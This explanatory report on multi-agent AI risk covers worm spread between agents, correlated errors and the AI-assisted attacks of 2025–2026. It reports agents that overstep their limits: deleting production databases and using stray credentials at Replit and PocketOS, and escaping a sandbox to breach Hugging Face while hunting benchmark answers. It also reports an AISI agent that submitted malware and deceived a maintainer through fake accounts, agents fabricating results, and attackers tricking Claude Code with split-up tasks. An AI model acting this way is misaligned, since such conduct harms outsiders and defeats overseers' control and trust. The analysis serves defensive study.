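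Suppose an infected purchasing agent writes to 20 others. Half of them process the message, and 4 per cent of those obey it. R is then 20 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.4. Including the first agent, the average outbreak reaches

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 agents

If better wording raises q to 0.2, R is 2 and the outbreak can grow, with an average of two new infections, then four, then eight. It may still die out by chance, which happens to about 18 per cent of outbreaks that start from one agent if the 20 contacts are independent. Growth slows when most of the agents within reach are already infected.

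Filtering messages lowers p, a more resistant model lowers q, and quick cleaning lowers n. Operators can also make some agents immune, and if R is 2, growth stops once more than half of the agents are immune. The pump firm can protect its own agent, but its suppliers decide whether to protect theirs.

The formula is least reliable when many agents run the same model, because an average q can then be misleading. Suppose an attacker has 25 messages, and one always works on that model while the other 24 never do. The average q is 4 per cent and the average R is 0.4, which looks safe, but the message that works has a q of 100 per cent and an R of 10. Real models are less consistent, but if a proven message works half the time, as in the 2026 injection competition, and agents pass it on whenever it works, R is still 5.

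Using several kinds of agents helps only if they don't infect each other too often. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers. An infected networked agent infects, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An infected isolated agent infects, on average, 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. The outbreak would die out within either group alone, but it grows when the groups can infect each other.

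Together, the two groups can sustain an outbreak, even though an operator who tested each group separately would conclude that both were safe. One infected networked agent leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 infections in its own group, including itself. Those four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, which become 1.6 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 2.9 as the infection spreads among them. These infect 2.9 × 0.55 ≈ 1.6 networked agents, so each round trip multiplies the outbreak by 1.6.

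### Laboratory worms since Morris II

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on unmodified OpenClaw, the assistant software used in *Agents of Chaos*. In one version, an infected agent in a group chat welcomes a new agent and asks it to add "setup" steps to its standing instructions. If the new agent agrees, it loads those steps every time it restarts and makes the same request to the next arrival.

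The team ran 2,250 trials with five models. In 63 per cent of them, the new agent saved the text, carried out the attacker's task after a restart and passed the text on. Rates for individual models ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent for MiniMax M2.5. Infected agents could try up to three times to spread the worm, which raised Kimi's rate from 22 per cent after one attempt to 40 per cent. In a separate test, the text survived five restarts in all 90 trials, and no agent removed it.

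| How the worm travelled | Success across five models | Average chain, out of a maximum of 5 hops |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious skill that the infected agent recommended | 82% | 4.8 |
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Text that the agent sent directly | 55% | 3.0 |

Text spread less far when agents sent it to each other directly than when it was in skills or web pages, which carried an exact copy. Models reworded direct messages, so after a few hops a "Coordinator directive" could become a "Peer suggestion", which the next agent was less likely to obey.

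Rewording by agents may not remain much of an obstacle to the spread of hostile text. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used models to develop hostile text that keeps its effect when agents summarise or paraphrase it. Their worm travelled three hops between different agent frameworks without being adapted to each one. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed, because Zha and Wang are withholding the detailed success rates and the names of the frameworks while the developers work on fixes.

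Zhang and colleagues also projected how their worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent reaches five peers per interaction cycle, which gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per cycle for the weakest model. In this projection, between 37 and 58 per cent of agents remained infected even if operators cleaned half the infected agents each cycle.

The projection is probably too pessimistic. It effectively assumes that every contacted agent processes the message (p = 1). It also assumes a uniform network, but an agent in a single group chat would keep contacting the same few peers and soon run out of new ones to infect. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect slower spread in real use, because agents would have other messages to handle and people might notice the strange requests.

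In one of their defence tests, blocking dangerous commands prevented the attacker's task, but infected agents still saved the text and passed it on. In another, running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment discarded after each session, ended the spread entirely because the agent could no longer make a lasting change to its instructions. OpenClaw already includes a sandbox, but none of the 82 public configuration files the team could read had it switched on.

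*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixing individual agents cannot resolve failures that spread. This seems too strong for worms, since each operator can turn on a sandbox separately. The claim is more accurate about sandbox adoption, because an operator who leaves the sandbox off also exposes other people's agents.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that spread between coding assistants through hostile text in shared code repositories. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports on a worm that uses a language model to break into computers on a test network. That worm doesn't need to persuade any agent, so ordinary patching and network barriers are the relevant defences.

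### Spread outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a report of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a later figure of over two million. These figures count registrations, so they may include many agents that rarely or never posted.

Humans also shape what is posted on Moltbook, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes it as having no human users in the loop. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the check meant to keep them out, and were running large spam campaigns and posting text with embedded prompt injections. Even real agents largely followed their creators' instructions about what to believe and how to communicate. A hostile post on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that an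 agent decided to attack or was infected by another agent.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 per cent of posts on the forum received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. If upvotes are a rough guide to readership, most posts have almost no readers, while a few have a great many. One popular hostile post could then infect many agents, even if the average R for all hostile posts were far below 1.

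Worms used in real attacks have so far relied on ordinary code. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, which compromised about 323 packages in the npm registry in May 2026. It wrote itself into the start-up settings of coding agents and editors, so it ran again whenever someone opened the project. It then stole credentials and copied itself into other projects on the same machine, all without having to mislead a model.

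Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a hidden instruction had spread through a population of agents, lain dormant and then caused large-scale destruction. Researchers have demonstrated each step separately, but he warns against treating those results as proof that the whole chain would work. An attack that succeeds 80 per cent of the time in one experiment may succeed much less often when it depends on several earlier steps.

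### Errors that look like agreement

Abuadbba and colleagues describe how an error can spread without an attacker. In their example, several agents are responding to a security incident together when one of them misreads a pattern in the logs. The others repeat its summary, and soon the mistake looks like a consensus.

Something similar could happen at the pump firm. The procurement agent reads that a supplier will close for a holiday and wrongly tells a planning agent that the supplier has stopped making valve housings. The planning agent records this. A week later, the procurement agent finds the record and takes it as confirmation. The manager now sees that two agents agree and approves an expensive order from another supplier.

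Agreement between agents is strong evidence only if they checked separately. If three agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. If two of them repeat what the first said, all three are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Doug and Mira's mutual reassurance in *Agents of Chaos* had this weakness. Agents that run the same model may make the same mistake even when they check separately.

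The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example in which a minor error eventually helps an attacker. A small flaw in how agents coordinate causes them to keep replanning and handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Parts of it fail, and the agents fill the gaps with invented results, which other agents accept as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious tool, which sends hostile instructions to the rest.

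*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists network effects as one possible cause. An error loop at the pump firm would be miscoordination, since both agents have the same goal of keeping the firm supplied with valve housings. The practical remedy is to store the original source with each claim and count supporting sources instead of agents. The procurement agent would then be able to trace the planning agent's record back to the message the procurement agent itself had sent.

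These accounts explain how errors could spread but do not measure how often they do. Such cases are hard to find afterwards because the logs may record that several agents agreed but not that they all relied on the same mistake.

### Depending on the same model or service

Suppose the pump firm buys valve housings from two suppliers so that one can fill in for the other. Each supplier uses an agent to accept orders, and each agent fails on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, both agents fail on the same day 0.01 per cent of days, or about once in 27 years. If both agents depend on the same rented model and every failure comes from that model, they fail together on 1 per cent of days, or three or four days a year. The firm then loses most of the benefit of having two suppliers, even though each is as reliable as before.

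The pump firm may not know that its suppliers use the same AI model. Its contracts name the suppliers but not the companies that provide their AI, and a supplier can change its model without telling anyone.

A shared component can also deliver an attack. Matsuoka describes an incident in July 2025 in which an attacker used an overly powerful access token to insert a hostile instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The instruction was to delete local files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented the code from running, and Amazon withdrew the release. Amazon's own update system distributed the instruction, so the attacker did not need a worm, and blocking messages between agents would not have helped.

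Central services also have a security advantage, because the provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. If each customer had run a separate copy, some would probably have remained vulnerable for months. Diversity reduces the chance that everyone fails together, but it also creates more systems to repair.

### Physical equipment, markets and internet services

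Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as pumps, power lines and production machinery. An agent can affect this equipment indirectly, even if it has no permission to operate it.

One of the pump firm's customers might be a water company whose agent plans maintenance. The agent reads a false notice about a bearing fault and schedules several pumps for inspection on the same day. Staff carry out the inspections as ordinary work orders, and the company loses capacity when demand is high. If other water companies use the same service, their agents may also take pumps out of use, and the companies then all order the same spare parts, so the false notice leads to a physical shortage.

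Several things could interrupt this sequence. An engineer might question the schedule, a control system might refuse to shut down too many pumps at once, or the company might have spare capacity. These safeguards work best if they do not depend on the same information as the agent. For example, an engineer who checks the false notice only by reading the agent's summary of it adds little protection.

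The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US cyber agency CISA, say agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. In December 2025, CISA and its partners also published principles for AI in operational technology, which call for human oversight and systems that fail safely. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is sensible but not always easy, because a mistake in maintenance planning that may be low-risk at one pumping station is not low-risk when repeated at 50.

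In finance, many agents may react to the same information in the same way. If a false report persuades several of them to sell, the price falls, and other agents may treat the fall as confirmation of the report. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, listed correlated behaviour in markets and dependence on a few outside providers among the main risks from AI.

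Experience with older trading bots may be only a partial guide to how AI agents will fail. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that those bots had fixed objectives and a limited set of actions, so an observer could mostly list their possible failures in advance. Such a list is much harder to write for an agent that chooses its own steps. The same applies to other internet services, where agents increasingly deal with each other without a person in between. Tang and Saadé recommend recording who authorised an action and how the decision passed through the system, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

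There is very little direct evidence that AI agents have caused physical damage or market disruption in this way. The warnings are based mainly on how these systems are connected and on failures of older software. This is a good reason to test the connections before agents gain more control, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely such damage or disruption is.

### The November 2026 outages

A series of failures in November 2026 showed how easily people can mistake separate faults for a spreading one. Within six days, Microsoft's email service failed for much of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several banks, and the National Security Agency lost its classified internal network. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber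 Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), officials had not tied any of the failures to hackers. The organisations gave different explanations.

Microsoft said the outage happened because a fix from July contained a hidden defect, traffic rose sharply, and nearly 14 per cent of capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding. A Microsoft executive said that neither a cyberattack nor AI tools had caused the outage.

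A failure can spread widely through a shared network without involving an AI agent, as one at the FAA showed. The agency's early findings pointed to two sites that flooded its network with data, including one where a contractor had been installing a new router. Instability spread to 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights after the ground stop, though not all because of it. The agency then disabled the same function on more than 60 other routers.

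AI may still have played an indirect part. It now finds software flaws faster, and organisations that hurry to fix them can introduce new faults. Senator Mark Warner blamed this rush for the outages. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the US director of national intelligence had attributed the NSA's outage to such patching, while the NSA itself cited routine maintenance. The two statements are compatible, since routine maintenance can include patching. The link to AI is weaker for Microsoft. Its defect came from a fix, but the company did not say that AI had found the original problem.

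No federal agency has published an investigation of the outages as a group. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created to study major incidents, has had no members since January 2025. Each organisation has mostly investigated itself, which makes any shared cause hard to find.

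## Agents that go beyond their task and harm outsiders

An AI agent can damage a system or break into a stranger's computer without anyone telling it to. When an agent causes harm, it can therefore be wrong to assume that an attacker was behind it, as many people assumed about the November outages.

Suppose the pump firm's manager tells the procurement agent to get 400 valve housings by Friday and then boards a long flight. Every supplier the firm deals with is out of stock. The agent should report that it can't fill the order. Instead, it finds a password for one supplier's stock system in an old email in the purchasing mailbox and uses it to move the firm's order ahead of another customer's. The other customer loses its housings, even though no attacker was involved.

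The manager's goal did not rule out any methods, and the task had no permitted solution. The agent had more access than the job required, and it kept searching after the ordinary methods failed. Persistence makes the other conditions more dangerous. If an agent can think of ten methods and eight are permitted, its first choice will probably be harmless, but once those eight have failed, only the forbidden ones are left. An employee would usually give up or ask somebody before then, but an agent does so only if its training or the software around it makes it.

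### Accidents inside an operator's own systems

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted a live company database anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin rolled the database back and recovered everything, according to Vanlightly.

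The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account whether or not it has any record of the reason. The agent had been able to change live data while working on software in development. SFist (2025) reported that Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and improving its tools for undoing changes.

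A similar accident on 24 April 2026 also affected the customers of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that when the agent's credentials did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help. The volume held the live database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a 30-hour outage followed.

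Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explained that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program with a token could delete one immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reported that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed these arrangements more than the model. He was right that the token and the badly placed backups were hazards before the agent was used. But an ordinary script would have stopped with an error when its credentials failed, instead of searching the disk for others.

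Other operators have had similar accidents. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a television show's finished season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products, and its count does not show how many agents worked without incident.

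### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026, it set agents a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

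A single run can produce many actions, so the share of runs affected is a better measure of how often agents went beyond their task. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, and the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
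| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

These samples are small. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.5 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of five would have a 13 per cent chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so the figure of 9 in 43 may overstate how often a run would go wrong without help from earlier ones.

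### How an agent tried to deceive a maintainer

In the most serious case, the agent noticed that a real developer's email address used an internet domain that also appeared in its test machine's records. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's open-source project, myNetwork, would give it control of a target in the test, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

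Strangers can propose changes to an open-source project through a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before adding the code. The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request that it described as a crash fix but that contained malware. It also emailed two developers under false identities. Material from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the agent also left a fake notice telling other AI agents that somebody had approved the change.

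Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent altered the code to make it look harmless and denied the accusation. It then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a user who had reviewed the code independently. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so the two accounts would not look coordinated.

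Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies from both accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. Counting opinions could not have settled the matter, because the same agent controlled both accounts defending the code.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. Its deception involved invented identities, a cover-up and deliberate timing, unlike false reports of completed work, which can result from a simple mistake. AISI had not previously seen such a clear case of unprompted deception in the real world.

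AISI's staff were not watching the test in real time. They discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Until then, the project's maintainer and a suspicious student had protected it, and neither had agreed to take part in a government test. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

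The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and these versions of the models are not on sale. The instructions did not forbid the agents from acting against people online. No agent broke out of its sandbox, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the test.

In some runs, AISI had also given the agents the wrong prompt, which led them to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. That probably encouraged more extreme attempts, but some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed.

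It is also unclear whether the agent thought the setting was real. Its reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes treated events as part of the test. The maintainer would have received the same malware either way, but the answer matters for training because deceiving a person the agent believes is fictional is a different fault from knowingly deceiving a real one.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

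Earlier that month, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had found an intruder in their systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

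Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of these alerts exposed the intrusion. Staff then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours rather than the usual days. They had first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines.

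This work showed that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, but not who was running it. The operator was OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI staff began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days after the intrusion had ended.

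Hugging Face had therefore worked out what happened before anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Attribution depended on OpenAI examining its own systems, and an operator with weaker monitoring might never have come forward. OpenAI also missed earlier signs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw unauthorised communication between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders handling a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

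OpenAI reports that the agents also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Per task, the ratio is

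(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This fits the idea that agents look for forbidden methods when the permitted ones fail, but it does not show how the same agents would have behaved on easier tasks.

Most of the agents already had the correct answer. They continued because they had read that the test's grader also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores. The intrusion also does not seem to have been an attempt to cause damage. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini, the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulated the result.

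The agents also influenced one another. One paused after noting in its reasoning that its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this message as authorisation. The second agent had no authority to give permission, so the message was much like a prompt injection, except that no human attacker had written it. Other agents saw the message board and refused to take part.

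### Disclosures from Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. By late July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

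The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautioned that this was not a controlled comparison.

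In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular had run that test too, and said the cause was the configuration problem that Anthropic had already described. The two disclosures are therefore evidence of a single containment failure at a shared supplier, but they are separate evidence of what different developers' models did once they were online.

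### Test conditions or a warning about deployment

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks calling these agents "rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, is more worried because agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes when those looked useful, even though the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it.

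There is good evidence that test conditions affect how agents behave. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But deployed agents also do far more work than agents in tests. If one run in five went wrong in a test, a 100-fold reduction would still leave one in 500 comparable runs. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because most office work is nothing like a hacking test.

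On the other hand, the accidents at Replit and PocketOS happened in commercial products, and nobody had asked those agents to hack anything. The PocketOS agent ran into an obstacle, found a credential that nobody had given it for the task and used it, much as the agents did at Hugging Face. The test conditions probably explain why agents attacked strangers, but not why agents exceed their instructions in general, which operators should already expect in ordinary use. There is much less evidence that agents will deceive or break into other organisations in ordinary use, and AISI found no clear sign of such activity outside tests.

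Experiments that change one condition at a time could help decide between these readings. Researchers could give the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks, with the filters on and off, and with and without clearly stated limits. If the unsanctioned actions disappeared once the task was solvable and the limits were clear, Mitchell's explanation would look right. If they continued in ordinary office tasks with the usual safeguards on, Hobbhahn's concern would be justified. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent takes unsanctioned actions in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, researchers would need about 3,000 independent runs without an incident.

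Records from real use would also help if they included the total number of tasks as well as the failures. The Decoder reports that the research organisation METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. METR and Redwood Research have already done this for the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

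Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure in these tests was that nobody was monitoring the agents. OpenAI's retrospective analysis supports this view, at least in its own case. The company found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The pump firm could run its own small experiment by giving a copy of its agent an order that no supplier can fill, leaving a dummy password in the test mailbox, and counting how often the agent reports that it has failed.

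## Attackers who use agents

During tests in 2026, agents broke into other organisations' systems although nobody wanted them to. Some criminals and spies now use their own agents to break in deliberately, while others take over an agent that the victim already has. An attacker's agent could target the pump firm even if the firm used no AI, but a thief can hijack the procurement agent only because the firm deployed one.

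### What agents change for an attacker

A thief who wants money will find a target worth attacking if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is the value of a success to the thief and c is the cost of the attempt. The smallest prize worth attacking is therefore c / p. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Skilled person | Agent with little supervision |
|---|---|---|
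| Cost per attempt | €2,000 | €20 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1% |
| Smallest prize worth attacking | €100,000 | €2,000 |

Suppose a break-in at the pump firm would bring in €20,000. For the skilled person, the attack takes €2,000 of work and has an expected return of €400, so they will choose another target. The agent is only half as likely to succeed, but its attack costs €20 and has an expected return of €200. Until now the firm was safe largely because it was too small to be worth attacking. The agent's attack is also harder to make unprofitable, because it breaks even at a 0.1 per cent chance of success, compared with 10 per cent for the person's. This calculation leaves out the risk of arrest, and it doesn't apply to a spy who wants one organisation's secrets at almost any price.

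Agents are also more persistent than human attackers. If one of the firm's 50 online logins still has its factory password, a person who tries ten of them has a one-in-five chance of finding it. An agent can try all 50 and do the same at the next firm.

Attackers trying to deceive people used to have to choose between sending one crude message to thousands and writing a careful message to one. An agent can read the pump firm's website, write to the purchasing manager about valve housings, and then write an equally specific message to someone at each of a thousand other firms. There is little good evidence of how common this is. The security company Darktrace found that 33 per cent of the malicious emails it observed in 2025 were longer than 1,000 characters, and took this as a sign that a language model had probably helped write them. But length is a poor test, because people wrote long scam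 letters well before language models existed.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

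Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the attackers had to deceive it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks for separate sub-agents, and each task looked legitimate by itself. For example, a sub-agent checking whether a password works can't easily tell that the password is stolen.

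People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing its work.

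Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second. But Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so if they did other work by hand or with different software, the true share was lower. The estimate is also weak evidence of how much the attack depended on people, since a few minutes choosing a target can matter more than hours of scanning.

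The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The need for checking probably gives victims only modest protection, because some checks are easy, such as trying a stolen password.

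The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source security-testing programs, and put their own effort into connecting these to the agent. Over ten days, Anthropic banned their accounts as it identified them. Nobody can cut off attackers in this way if they run an open model on their own machines.

### Attacks in late 2026

By late 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. It had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were combining "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made agent systems designed for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

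ARTEX, the framework receiving the most attention, appeared in July 2026. Attackers were misusing it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces. The FBI found that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another campaign, against customers of a cloud backup service, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts.

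The developer of ARTEX withdrew it in October, but copies were already circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, so this is not a count of attackers. The figures suggest that withdrawing an open-source tool does little to stop its spread once people have copied it.

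On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning to agent-based attacks in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order directs it to use the term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Skinner also reports that the US cyber agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The FBI did not give the number of incidents.

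Without numbers, it is hard to know how much the overall danger has grown. If existing criminals switch from manual methods to agents, AI-assisted attacks increase even if the total number of attacks stays the same. The NCSC finds the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so agents may also be overrepresented among the attacks that defenders notice. Three weeks before the NCSC's post, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's earlier article, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

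*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) notes that some incidents reported to the NCSC caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for later activity. The agencies' warnings are good evidence that criminals now use agents routinely, but weaker evidence of how many additional attacks have resulted.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft of the period began with fairly traditional methods. In June 2026, an engineer on the wallet team at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance downloaded a software tool that attackers had tampered with. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that a person familiar with the incident told Reuters the malicious version was advertised above the real one in search results. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials.

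That dealt with the computer, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and whom he worked with. They next approached a colleague who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a job at a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The colleague then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

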